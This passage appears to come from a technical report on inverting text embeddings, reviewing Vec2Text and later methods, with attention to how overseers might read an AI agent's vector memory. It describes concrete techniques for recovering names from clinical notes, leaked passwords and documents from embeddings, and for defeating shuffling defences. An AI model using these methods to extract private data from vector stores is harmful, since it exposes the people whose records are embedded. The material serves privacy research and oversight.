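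If the pattern holds for current encoders, the averaged vectors of Gemini Embedding 2 should be easier to turn back into text than the end-marker vectors of the Qwen3 models. The 92% rate comes from one encoder that suits the method particularly well, so an overseer would have to measure the rate for the encoder the agent uses.

### Names in clinical notes

Wikipedia passages aren't secret, so Morris and colleagues also tested more sensitive text, the hospital notes they had used to test the base model. The notes come from MIMIC-III, an intensive care database, and had placeholders in place of patients' names. For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) had replaced the placeholders with invented names, drawing first and last names at random from US government lists. They wanted to know whether a language model trained on the notes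 would reveal which patient had which illness, and their simple methods did no better than guessing the most common conditions.

Morris and colleagues tested how much of a note can be recovered from its embedding. They selected notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR. Vec2Text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, although it reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly. The base model, which makes a single guess, recovered 11% of full names and no complete notes.

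The random names make this evidence stronger. A decoder that has recovered "Angela" from a vector might add "Merkel" from general knowledge, and Tragoudaras and colleagues found that encoders can also reintroduce famous names. In these notes, the first name doesn't help predict the surname, so the surname has to come from the vector. Lehman and colleagues did exclude the rarest surnames, using only those that appeared at least 400 times in the census data.

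Names survived much better than whole notes. The notes are full of abbreviations, slashes and stray symbols, and the corrector was trained on Wikipedia, which contains many more surnames than nursing shorthand. In the note about Rhona Arntson, most of the shorthand came back in the wrong order or with the wrong characters. Morris and colleagues also used a program to extract medical terms from the true and reconstructed notes. Generic words such as "arrived" and "transferred" had the highest recovery rate, and detailed descriptions, including terms like "hypoxic" and a record of when ventilation stopped, had the lowest.

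An agent's working notes are terse and full of private abbreviations, so they probably have more in common with these than with an encyclopedia. If an auditor wants to know which people an agent has dealt with, recovering 89% of full names is enough to decide which records deserve a closer look. Recovery is likely to be less useful to an auditor who needs to know when something happened.

### Removing the feedback, spoiling the start

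Vec2Text differs from the earlier decoders in that it uses two models instead of one, makes many passes over the text, and re-embeds each draft. Morris and colleagues tested whether the re-embedding was essential by training another corrector that received the target embedding and the draft, but not the draft's embedding. After 50 greedy rounds, it had reconstructed 4.2% of passages exactly, while the corrector that also received the draft's embedding had risen from 1.5% to 52.0%.

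Without feedback, the corrector can still replace a clumsy phrase or a town that doesn't fit the country, but it learns nothing new from one round to the next, and its scores soon stop rising. Feedback measures how far the draft is from the target in each round, and in what direction. Nearly all of the exact matches depend on those measurements, which seriously limits anyone who has a copy of a vector store but can't query the encoder that filled it.

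The other test concerned the first draft. Morris and colleagues replaced it with various useless texts and ran 20 rounds of correction.

| Starting text | Exact match after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Base model's draft | 51.6% |
| Random tokens | 50.0% |
| The word "the", 32 times | 49.8% |
| An unrelated sentence about a motorcycle | 52.0% |

The starting text made practically no difference. Starting from a sensible first draft scored 0.4 points lower than starting from the motorcycle sentence, a negligible gap. The base model is therefore useful mainly in training, where it supplies the mistakes the corrector learns from.

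Starting from random tokens removes the worry that a fluent reconstruction merely repeats a story from the first draft, since random tokens contain no story. An overseer could check for the first draft's influence by running the correction from several different starting texts. If all the runs end at the same note, the first draft didn't determine it.

The greedy results in these tests don't match the main table, which has 40.2% after 20 rounds and 40.6% after 50. Morris and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Seputis and Langerak, who got 59.1% after 50 greedy rounds, suspect that some of the original experiments used other versions of the model. The absolute score for greedy correction is uncertain by ten or twenty points, but comparisons within one experiment are safe, and the gap between 4% and 52% is far too large for a change of version to explain.

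### Checking an answer without the original

Re-embedding also makes it possible to test the final text without seeing the original. The encoder is a fixed function, so the right text must produce the target vector again, apart from tiny rounding errors. If the similarity between the two vectors is clearly below 1, the reconstruction is wrong somewhere.

A failed test doesn't show where the error is, but the overseer can search for it. Suppose a reconstruction says that Maria approved the payment and scores 0.998. The overseer can replace "Maria" with each other employee's name, embed each version and compare it with the stored vector. If "Marta" brings the similarity to 1, the original passage named Marta. This search takes a few dozen calls to the encoder and prevents a false accusation against Maria.

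A similarity of 1 proves the text correct only if no other text has the same embedding. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found pairs of texts with *similar* embeddings and no words in common. Accepting any similarity above, say, 0.95 would let such pairs through, but requiring a similarity of 1 would exclude them. Very few of the reconstructions that Morris and colleagues examined had a high similarity and a low BLEU score.

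On a related question, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token in the usual kind of text-generating transformer. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing weights that give two different prompts the same vector, and training by gradient descent doesn't lead to such weights. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

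The theorem doesn't cover GTR, which averages the vectors of all tokens. It comes closer to covering encoders like Qwen3's, which use the vector at an end marker. But a store usually keeps only the direction of that vector and rounds its numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that such rounding can create collisions. Two vectors can also differ by too little to measure. Still, the result makes exact collisions between ordinary short notes seem unlikely.

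Nikolaou and colleagues also show that the test is more powerful when there are more vectors to compare. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the vectors that a language model computes at every position. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can try tokens for the first position until one reproduces the first vector, then move on to the second, and so on to the end. It never has to revise because it confirms each token before going further. An ordinary embedding allows only one comparison for the whole passage, so Vec2Text needs a trained corrector. Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last vector alone, which they leave to future work.

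In practice, it is hard to decide how close to 1 a similarity must be to count as 1. For the 81-token passages, the average similarity was 0.99 after beam search, but 92% of the reconstructions contained an error. The same score can also reflect different accuracy for different encoders. At 32 tokens, the first guesses for ada-002 had a higher average similarity than those for GTR (0.94 against 0.91) but a lower BLEU score. Hannibal046's program stops only when the similarity equals 1. An overseer could find a suitable threshold by embedding known notes twice, to see how much rounding alone lowers the score, and then embedding them with one name changed, to see how much a small error lowers it.

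The overseer also has to reproduce every step between the note and the stored vector. The missing layer in the original experiment did no harm because Morris and colleagues left it out both when they made the target vectors and when they checked the drafts. If the targets had come from a store that used GTR correctly, even a perfect reconstruction would have failed the test. The same could happen if a provider updated its encoder, or if the agent's software added a heading to each note before embedding it.

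A vector may also not be the embedding of any text. The *vec2text* documentation describes blending the embeddings of the sentence about Jack Morris and the opening from Dickens. From an even blend, the method produced a text in which Morris is a student in New York and it was the epoch of wisdom. Someone who didn't know about the blending might take this for an eccentric note. From a blend of 80% Morris and 20% Dickens, the method returned the Morris sentence word for word. If the two original vectors had a similarity of 0.7, that sentence would score only about 0.99 against the blend. A correct reconstruction can therefore fail the test if the vector was altered after encoding.

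## How much survives when the text is longer or less ordinary?

The 92% result applies to 32-token passages from Wikipedia, which also supplied the training texts. An agent's notes vary in length and rarely read like an encyclopedia. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on collections from BEIR, a set of benchmarks for search systems. On Quora questions, which average about 16 tokens, BLEU was 95.5 and 66% of reconstructions were exact. On news articles cut off at 128 tokens, BLEU was 14.5.

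### Longer passages

In 2025, Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated nine of these tests for *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, using the released weights. The original paper doesn't state the search settings, so they inferred from the code and logs that it used the ada-002 version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, with 50 rounds of correction and a beam of eight. They sampled 200 passages from each collection, while the original samples ranged from 90 to 200.

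| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues | Token F1, original | Token F1, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 99 | 99 |
| Signal1M (tweets) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 93 | 80 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86 | 85 |
| Climate-FEVER (Wikipedia) | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 | 83 | 81 |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 73 | 53 |
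| Robust04 (news) | 127 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 55 | 44 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 60 | 43 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 127 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 57 | 44 |
| TREC-News (news) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 52 | 36 |

The BLEU scores for Quora, MS MARCO and Robust04 were within two points of the originals, and Climate-FEVER was ten points higher. The other five were lower, with NQ and BioASQ at less than half their original scores. Seputis and colleagues found signs in the logs that the original experiments had used several versions of the model, some with more training, and they suspect that small samples also contributed to the differences. Anyone who downloads the public weights can expect the lower figures.

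Morris and colleagues report that even at 128 tokens, the reconstructions were generally within three tokens of the right length. A reconstruction with a token F1 of 40 or 50 usually includes enough nouns to identify the subject, but a BLEU score of 8 or 15 means that few phrases of the original survive.

The collections differ in subject and style as well as length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. NQ and another collection, HotpotQA, both consist of Wikipedia passages averaging 95 tokens, yet Morris and colleagues got a BLEU score of 33 on NQ and 47 on HotpotQA.

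Recovery also depends on the length of text a model was trained on. The ada-002 version built for 32 tokens recovered 60.9% of MS MARCO passages of that length exactly. Morris and colleagues never released it, so Seputis and colleagues tested the 128-token version on the same kind of passage. It recovered 4.8% exactly, compared with 8.1% of passages of 81 tokens. In further tests on MS MARCO, each of the two public models did best at the length it was trained on.

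Seputis and colleagues have no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens. Truncation may be the cause, because the same model recovered even shorter Quora texts almost perfectly. Quora questions are complete, while a web passage cut off after 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence. Most of the model's training passages fitted within its limit and ended naturally, so a text that breaks off may be as unlike its training data as a text on a new subject. An overseer who trains an inversion model on an agent's notes should therefore cut the training notes where the agent's software cuts them.

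Longer passages would probably be harder to recover even with well-matched training. Take an encoder that averages $n$ token vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$:

$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i$$

If replacing "Marta" with "Maria" changes one token's vector by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, the embedding of an $n$-token text moves by $\delta/n$. For small movements, the gap between cosine similarity and 1 grows with the square of the distance moved, so a passage four times as long has one-sixteenth of the gap. If the wrong name lowers the similarity to 0.998 in a note of 32 tokens, it lowers it to about 0.9999 in a note of 128. Real encoders are less regular, because a different name also changes the vectors of the words around it. Still, the feedback guiding the corrector weakens as the text gets longer, and so does the overseer's check on the final answer.

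### Passwords, health questions and code

Vec2Text can recover some passwords exactly from their embeddings, even though a password has little meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and colleagues took passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000webhost, sorted by strength into easy, medium and hard classes, and embedded 1,000 from each. The 128-token version of Vec2Text, which was trained on web passages, recovered exactly 36% of the easy passwords (the class includes "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones ("tribon1399") and 4% of the hard ones. The hard class includes both random strings and runs of words such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", and the hard passwords it recovered may well be mostly runs of words.

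The GTR version recovered no passwords, although its token F1 on the easy ones was 37, about the same as the other model's. Seputis and colleagues suggest its smaller training set may explain the failure. It had also trained on passages cut to 32 tokens, so it had little training in ending its output after three or four.

Each password in this experiment was the whole text. A password would probably be harder to recover from a longer note about a supplier's website, where it would be one detail among many. A 4% success rate is still serious, because a thief can confirm a candidate by re-embedding it, without trying to log in.

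In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes compared five kinds of text of roughly equal length. They trained Vec2Text for three encoders (GTR, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed) and tested each on 800 samples of every kind. All samples were between 60 and 80 characters, or very roughly 15 to 20 tokens of ordinary prose. The kinds included general and health-related instructions, which are requests that people might type to a chatbot, and paraphrases written by a language model.

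| Exact match | GTR | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Nearly all these rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer encoders are safer. Even with GTR, the encoder behind the 92% result, the attack recovered only 9% of the Wikipedia passages, although they are shorter than the original ones. The attack was much weaker because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and didn't use beam search over drafts, which had more than doubled the exact matches for GTR in 2023. They also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on single lines, the sort of mismatch that lowered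 the scores of Seputis and colleagues. Under identical search settings, the two commercial encoders leaked more than GTR in every row.

Even that ranking is uncertain, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each model once and report no margins of error. The first-guess model for text-embedding-3-small was also trained for about four times as many steps as the one for GTR, so the gap between the columns may be partly due to training.

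The differences between rows are harder to interpret. Many health questions follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...", so a decoder that has learned the template needs only the name of the disease from the vector. With code, a misplaced bracket prevents an exact match, and a decoder trained on web prose has rarely seen brackets in those positions. The paraphrases restate the original instructions in less common words, and recovery fell for all three encoders. This is consistent with a decoder that relies on familiar phrasing, though Elaasar and Lopes caution that the paraphrases also differ from the originals in other ways.

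Elaasar and Lopes didn't include a baseline in which the decoder gets no embedding, or the embedding of a different text. Such a baseline would show how much of the score comes from the vector. Blind guessing is very unlikely to reproduce 47% of health questions word for word. But any two questions about symptoms might have quite a high BERTScore, so without the baseline we can learn little about the vector from the 97.9 for those questions. An overseer cares most about the disease, the supplier or the amount, which a template doesn't supply.

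### Beyond 128 tokens

Morris and colleagues didn't test Vec2Text on passages longer than 128 tokens, although many encoders accept thousands. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tested passages of up to 256 tokens using a related kind of vector, the one that a text-generating model such as Llama computes at the last token of a passage. They trained a small network to convert this vector into several vectors that a second language model could process as if they were tokens. The second model then generated the passage in one attempt, without re-embedding anything.

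Zhao and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which is close to token F1 but runs from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.2-3B, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.46 for 16-token passages to 0.30 for 128-token passages, and it was still 0.30 at 256 tokens. Another language model scored whether the reconstructions kept the topic, and those scores stayed at or above 0.68. The study also included the kind of control that Elaasar and Lopes lacked. When vectors were paired with unrelated passages in training, performance collapsed, so the decoder's knowledge of English can't explain the results by itself.

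These vectors come from a model trained to predict the next token, so the figures don't apply directly to a search encoder. Vec2Text also did worse on these vectors. When Zhao and colleagues retrained it for 32-token passages, 50 rounds of correction did not improve on the first guess for Wikipedia text. The researchers suggest that such vectors are less informative for editing a draft.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports a similar levelling-off with a search encoder called Contriever. As texts grew from 16 to 128 tokens, token F1 stayed between 48 and 53, while the cosine similarity of the reconstructions to their targets fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The paper conjectures that embeddings of longer texts discard more detail. The steady F1 may hide a loss of names and numbers, because any two long English passages share many common words, and this chance overlap rises with length.

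Evidence from search supports this. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied documents whose relevance to a query depends on one short passage, such as a passkey in a text of more than 4,000 tokens. When the document was embedded in one pass, that passage often had too little influence on the vector for the search to find the document. When they instead split each document into chunks, embedded every chunk separately and combined the results into a single vector, one encoder's score on the long passkey tests rose from 30 to 90.

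The encoder had diluted the passkey when processing the whole document at once. Lack of space wasn't the cause, since the combined vector is no larger than the original. The result shows only that the improved vector now matches a question about the passkey, not that anyone could recover the passkey from it. For an overseer, it matters how an agent's software splits text before embedding it, because a memory with one vector per sentence should be far easier to read than one with a single vector for a day's log.

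### Room for the text

When a decoder fails on a long passage, the missing words may be absent from the vector, or they may be present in a form that the decoder can't use. Counting bits settles only part of this. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, state the limit for a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

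$$L\le\frac{d\times b}{\log_2|V|}$$

Here $L$ is the longest text that the vector could specify if every sequence of tokens were possible. A 32-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs at most about 480 bits, or 15 per token. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 768 numbers holds 12,288 bits, enough for 821 tokens. The vectors of ada-002 have twice as many numbers, yet Vec2Text's scores on them had already dropped steeply when texts reached 81 tokens. Text of that length needs only about a twentieth of the vector's capacity, so a lack of capacity can't explain the drop.

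But a vector can have room for the text without containing it. An encoder could write the ID number of a passage's first token into the vector and fill the rest with zeros. Its vectors would still have 12,288 bits, but they would contain only 15 bits of the text. A real encoder fills all its numbers, but it could fill them with overlapping information about the topic and nothing about the wording. Only experiments can show whether the wording is there too.

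Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a vector can hold when it is optimized to store a single text. They put one vector in front of a language model's input and adjusted it until the model, with its weights fixed, predicted the chosen text. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% predicted correctly when the model was given the true preceding tokens. The result was the same for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so it didn't depend on the model having memorized the text in training.

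With words drawn at random, the limit fell to 792 tokens. But by the paper's measure, the vector supplied nearly as much information for random words (about 4,500 bits) as for books (about 4,900). The limit therefore depends on how unpredictable a text is rather than on its length. Much of an agent's routine note is predictable and uses little of the vector's capacity, but account numbers and unusual names use far more per token.

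Capacity also depends on the model that decodes the vector. *Memory Tokens* (2025) ran a similar experiment on 20 texts of about 200 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 20 exactly from one vector each, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced seven, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced one. GPT-2 reproduced none, although its vectors have 768 numbers, like GTR's, which is more than enough by the formula above. The paper compares its results with those of 500xCompressor, an earlier system whose trained encoder produces the vector in one pass. That system reached a ROUGE-1 of only about 0.6 with texts of similar length and a similar Llama model.

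That comparison is closer to an agent's situation. The vectors in the capacity experiments came from a long search for numbers that would make one particular model output one particular text. A search encoder processes a passage once and isn't trained to make it recoverable. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) notes that recovering a document's words from a compressed vector is strictly harder than estimating how well two documents match, and that the known guarantees for recovery require more dimensions. An encoder can therefore have enough dimensions for good search results but too few to reconstruct the text.

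Recovering a passage proves that its wording was in the vector, but the wording may still be there when a decoder fails. Vec2Text recovered passages that single-guess decoders had missed, and beam search more than doubled the exact matches for 81-token passages. Nobody knows how much of the rest a better method would recover.

An overseer can re-embed a known note with one name changed to help set a threshold for the similarity check. The same test shows whether the vector of a long note distinguishes one supplier from another. If the two vectors differ by no more than the rounding in the store, no decoder can tell those suppliers apart.

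### Different texts with the same vector

When two texts have exactly the same vector, the wording that differs between them can't be recovered from it. Some of these collisions happen before the text reaches the encoder's network. Many encoders convert all text to lower case, so "Marta" and "marta" get the same vector. Software may also cut off input above a maximum length. Two reports that are identical up to that point then get the same vector, and nothing the agent wrote after it is in the store. An overseer should find out the limit before trying to read long records.

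Further collisions must exist in principle, because at 822 tokens or more there are more possible token sequences than vectors of 768 16-bit numbers. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, however, so this doesn't show whether two sensible notes ever share a vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that exact collisions are almost impossible in text-generating transformers. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Weights drawn at random therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector.

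Their experiments used 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, and only a distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a collision. In GPT-2, the smallest distance between prompts grew with their length at first and then levelled off, so longer texts didn't crowd together. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and there were still no collisions.

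An auditor may have to tell apart two notes that differ in one name, which is harder than telling apart most of these pairs, because prompts drawn at random differ in nearly every word. The exhaustive test does include pairs that differ in a single token, but that token is the last one, and the test compares the vectors computed at that position. A changed name in the middle of a long note would have to affect a vector computed many tokens later.

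Encoders that average their token vectors can turn different sets of vectors into the same embedding, a weakness the theorem doesn't address. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do two copies of (0.5, 0.5). *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) measured how often different patterns of token vectors have similar averages. It found little of this collapse over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, and encoders trained for search tended to show less than the models they started from. The measure fell from 0.139 for nomic-bert-2048 to 0.122 for nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which was trained from it. This makes sense because training pushes unrelated texts apart, but the text pairs here were also chosen at random.

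*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), which inverts averaged embeddings of genetic sequences, distinguishes exact collisions from near collisions. Unique recovery is impossible when two sequences have the same vector, but may only become less stable when their vectors are very close but not equal. The paper found no exact collisions in its sample, though it notes that a finite sample can't establish that an encoder gives every sequence its own vector, or that anyone could invert the encoder in practice.

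Near collisions are the bigger concern for an agent's memory. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured how close each document's embedding is to its nearest neighbour after exact duplicates were removed. The rate of near-duplicates rose with the size of the collection, at first along a predictable curve and then much faster. An agent that logs thousands of similar payments will fill its store with close neighbours. "Marta approved 900 euros" and "Marta approved 950 euros" have different vectors, but a reconstruction of one could easily come out as the other. Morris and colleagues saw no trouble from collisions in their tests, but those tests used varied public text, where close neighbours are less common than in a bookkeeper's log.

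### A thousand vectors for one page

Some stores avoid squeezing a whole page into one vector. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, attacked search systems that treat each page as an image, divide it into small patches and keep one vector per patch. Their main target, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, stores an average of 1,241 vectors per page, each with 320 numbers. That makes about 400,000 numbers, roughly 500 times as many as in a GTR embedding. To score a page against a query, the system finds the best-matching patch for each of the query's vectors and adds up the matches:

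$$S(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

The attack has to produce a picture of a page with legible text. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator that starts from random noise and turns it into a page in 50 steps, guided by the stored vectors. A model trained to predict the picture directly would output an average of all the pages that fit the vectors, blurring every letter the vectors don't determine. They trained the generator on about 683,000 public pages, tested it on 2,000 others from eight professional fields, and used text-recognition software to read the results.

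The reconstructed pages contained 47.4% of the original words, and 45.0% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. Unlike Elaasar and Lopes, Liu and colleagues ran baselines. Without the stored vectors, the generator recovered 0.1% of the words. Returning the training page with the most similar vectors recovered 23.4% of the words, because pages of the same kind share so much vocabulary, but only 14.6% of the numbers and names. So anyone with a large collection of similar documents could recover about half of the 47.4%, while most of the recovered numbers and names come from the store.

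Liu and colleagues picked one table of statistics as an illustration, in which 59 of 60 numbers were reconstructed correctly. The other changed from 58 to −53. Because the generator's mistakes look as sharp as its correct text, nothing on the page marks that figure as doubtful.

Liu and colleagues also tested two ways of storing the vectors that might hinder an attack. The first, pooling, merges similar vectors to save space. Threefold pooling reduced word recovery to 7.6% and ninefold pooling to 8.1%, both below the nearest-page baseline, while search quality dropped by about 2% at most. These low figures may reflect the limits of this attack more than a loss of content. After ninefold pooling, a page still has about 137 vectors, or 44,000 numbers, which would be ample room for its text, and the attack didn't try to work out which parts of the page the merged vectors came from. They call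 inverting pooled stores an open problem.

Shuffling shows that a failed attack can be misleading. This defense stores all the vectors in random order, which doesn't affect search because the scoring formula ignores order. Word recovery fell to 8.4%, as low as with pooling. Liu and colleagues then trained another model, in under an hour, to predict each vector's place on the page from the vectors themselves. With the order restored, recovery rose to 23.1% of words and 21.2% of numbers and names. When they used the reconstructed pages as search queries, the original page ranked first among 19,252 pages for 93.5% of queries, compared with 3.8% before the order was restored. The shuffled vectors still contained information about their order because the encoder computes each patch's vector in the context of the whole page.

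The results depend heavily on the encoder. With a second system, ColQwen3.5-4.5B, the same attack recovered 7.9% of words, well below that system's nearest-page baseline of 22.3%. This attack had less training data, but that doesn't explain the poor result, because an attack on the first system with the same reduced data recovered 55.5%. Yet for 70.2% of the pages reconstructed from the second system, the original page still ranked first. An overseer who already has the documents could therefore use the vectors to identify which of them an agent has stored, even when hardly any of the text is legible.

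Liu and colleagues cannot verify which parts of a reconstructed page are right. They suggest generating several versions from the same vectors and trusting only what the versions share. A first comparison is encouraging, since two versions agreed with each other about as much as each agreed with the original. An overseer with the encoder might also re-encode the reconstructed page and compare it with the store patch by patch. A mismatch would show where on the page the error is, while a single vector for the whole text could show only that there is one.

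## Can a vector be read without the encoder that made it?

Vec2Text needs the encoder to make its training data and, as Morris and colleagues explain, again before every correction. An overseer may not have access to the encoder. Its supplier may retire it while the vectors it made remain in the store, or change it so that a note written today gets a different vector than it would have last year. A company that sells a finished agent may withhold the encoder and give an auditor only an export of the vectors.

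Several newer methods need less access to the encoder. Some query it without any training specific to it, and others work from previously embedded texts and their vectors. One method, vec2vec, needs only vectors and a different encoder. In general, methods with less access recover less of the text.

### Finding out which encoder it was

Sometimes the encoder is public, but the overseer doesn't know which one it is. An overseer with one logged note and its stored vector can embed the note with every public encoder that produces vectors of the right length, and look for one whose output has a similarity of 1 with the stored vector.

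Raelijohn and colleagues showed in July 2026 that search results can also give the encoder away. Their attacker sends a query to a retrieval system and sees which documents come back, without scores or ranking. The attacker then runs the same query over the same documents with each candidate encoder, and compares the two sets of results with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

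Here $S_v$ is the set of documents from the real system and $S_c$ is the set from the candidate. If the system returns documents A, B and C and the candidate returns A, B and D, they share two of the four distinct documents, so $J=0.5$. The right encoder should always give $J=1$, so the attacker can rule out a candidate after a single mismatch.

Raelijohn and colleagues tried to tell 13 open encoders apart by the documents each retrieved from a set of about 7,400 web passages. Of the 7,433 questions a language model wrote about the passages, 1,249 distinguished all the encoders when the system returned three documents per query, and 4,547 did when it returned five. Meaningless strings of letters were more reliable. All 11 worked, probably because training gives encoders no consistent place to put them. When search results had to meet a minimum similarity of 0.5, none of the strings worked,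 but 580 of the questions still did.

This attack assumes that the documents are public, which an agent's memories aren't. But an auditor with an export of the vectors doesn't need the documents, and could instead embed a question with each candidate encoder, search the exported vectors, and check whether the agent's own search returns the same records. If the supplier has fine-tuned its encoder (trained it further on other data), enough queries should show that it isn't any of the public candidates.

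### Querying the encoder without training for it

ZSInvert, the method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, lets an ordinary language model search for a text that matches the vector. It writes the text one token at a time and keeps 30 partial texts. The language model proposes 30 likely next tokens for each, the encoder embeds all 900 extended texts, and the search keeps the 30 with the highest score:

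$$\mathrm{score}(x_{\le t})=\cos\big(f(x_{\le t}),\,e\big)$$

The language model only supplies plausible continuations, and the search uses the target vector to choose among them. Without a starting text, the search has too many possible directions, so it works in stages. The first prompt is "tell me a story", which produces a rough text on roughly the right subject. The next prompt asks for a sentence similar to that text, and the search starts again from the first word. A correction model then uses the candidates produced so far to generate an estimate of the original text, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

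The correction model doesn't take a vector as input, so the same model can be used with every encoder. The researchers trained it in ten minutes on rough inversions, made with the encoder Contriever, of 400 web passages. They tested it on 32-token passages from MS MARCO with four encoders.

| Encoder | Token F1 before correction | Token F1 after | Cosine similarity before | Cosine similarity after |
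|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GTR | 32 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GTE | 38 | 53 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The model helped most with encoders it hadn't been trained on, so it must have learned something general about how rough inversions differ from real text. But every correction that improved the wording also moved the embedding away from the target, so always choosing the text with the highest similarity would have kept the worse reconstruction. Among rough drafts, similarity to the target is a poor guide to which has more of the right words.

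These scores are far below Vec2Text's, but some reconstructions contain useful facts. In one passage, removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. ZSInvert's reconstruction rearranged the sentence but kept both numbers.

The researchers also ran ZSInvert without the correction model on emails from the energy company Enron, each cut to 32 tokens. Token F1 was between 22 and 35 for three encoders and 64 for Contriever. GPT-4 compared each reconstruction with its original and classified 82 to 92% of the reconstructions, depending on the encoder, as leaking at least some information. One email was about printing something in St. Lucie County and a picture making money, and its reconstruction mentioned St. Lucie, printing and the picture.

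The "any information" criterion is easy to meet, since a reconstruction that conveys only that an email offers congratulations would pass. The study also doesn't report how often GPT-4 passed a reconstruction of a different email. The result is evidence that reconstructions can reveal an email's topic and some names, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could rely on a particular name or amount.

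ZSInvert needs no training for a new encoder, but it needs many queries for each passage. At 900 texts per token, one search for a 32-token passage embeds about 28,000 texts, and the nine rounds used for MS MARCO would embed around 250,000. Vec2Text needs 5 million embeddings for training but only about 3,200 per passage afterwards. By this estimate, Vec2Text uses fewer queries in total once there are more than about 20 passages to reconstruct.

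Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, cut the number of queries by predicting most of the encoder's answers. Their method also extends a text token by token with a language model, but it embeds the candidates with a local encoder that the reader runs for free. A matrix $W$ converts each local vector into a prediction of the vector that the target encoder would return. Only the most promising candidates go to the target encoder, and its answers improve the matrix:

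$$\min_{W}\sum_i\big\|e_iW-\tilde e_i\big\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad W=\big(E^{\top}E+\lambda I\big)^{-1}E^{\top}\tilde E$$

For each candidate $i$ that the reader has submitted, $e_i$ is the local vector and $\tilde e_i$ is the one from the target encoder. The matrices $E$ and $\tilde E$ hold these vectors as rows, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in $W$. Early in the search, the reader has far fewer answers than there are numbers in a vector, so infinitely many matrices would fit them perfectly, and the penalty favors one with small entries. If each vector had a single number, and the only answer so far paired a local 2 with a target 3, plain least squares would give $W=1.5$. With the penalty of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues used, $W$ would be 6/4.1, or about 1.46.

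Zero2Text recomputes $W$ after every batch of query results, so the map fits the texts currently in the search. It ranks candidates by the language model's score plus their predicted similarity to the target, and gives the similarity more weight as the predictions become more accurate. It also sends fewer queries for each successive token. Reconstructing one text takes about 2,180 queries on average, mostly short fragments, totaling 14,000 tokens.

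Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on 200 web passages and 200 biomedical texts. They report ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Depending on the encoder, Zero2Text scored 19 to 26 out of 100 on the web passages and 17 to 26 on the biomedical texts. The specialised subject hardly lowered the scores because Zero2Text has no training data of its own that could differ from the target.

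The paper's comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. Vec2Text scored 8 or 9, but Kim and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 texts instead of 5 million, so the comparison shows which method does best with very little data. An overseer with ten days of computing time and an encoder to query would still get much more from Vec2Text.

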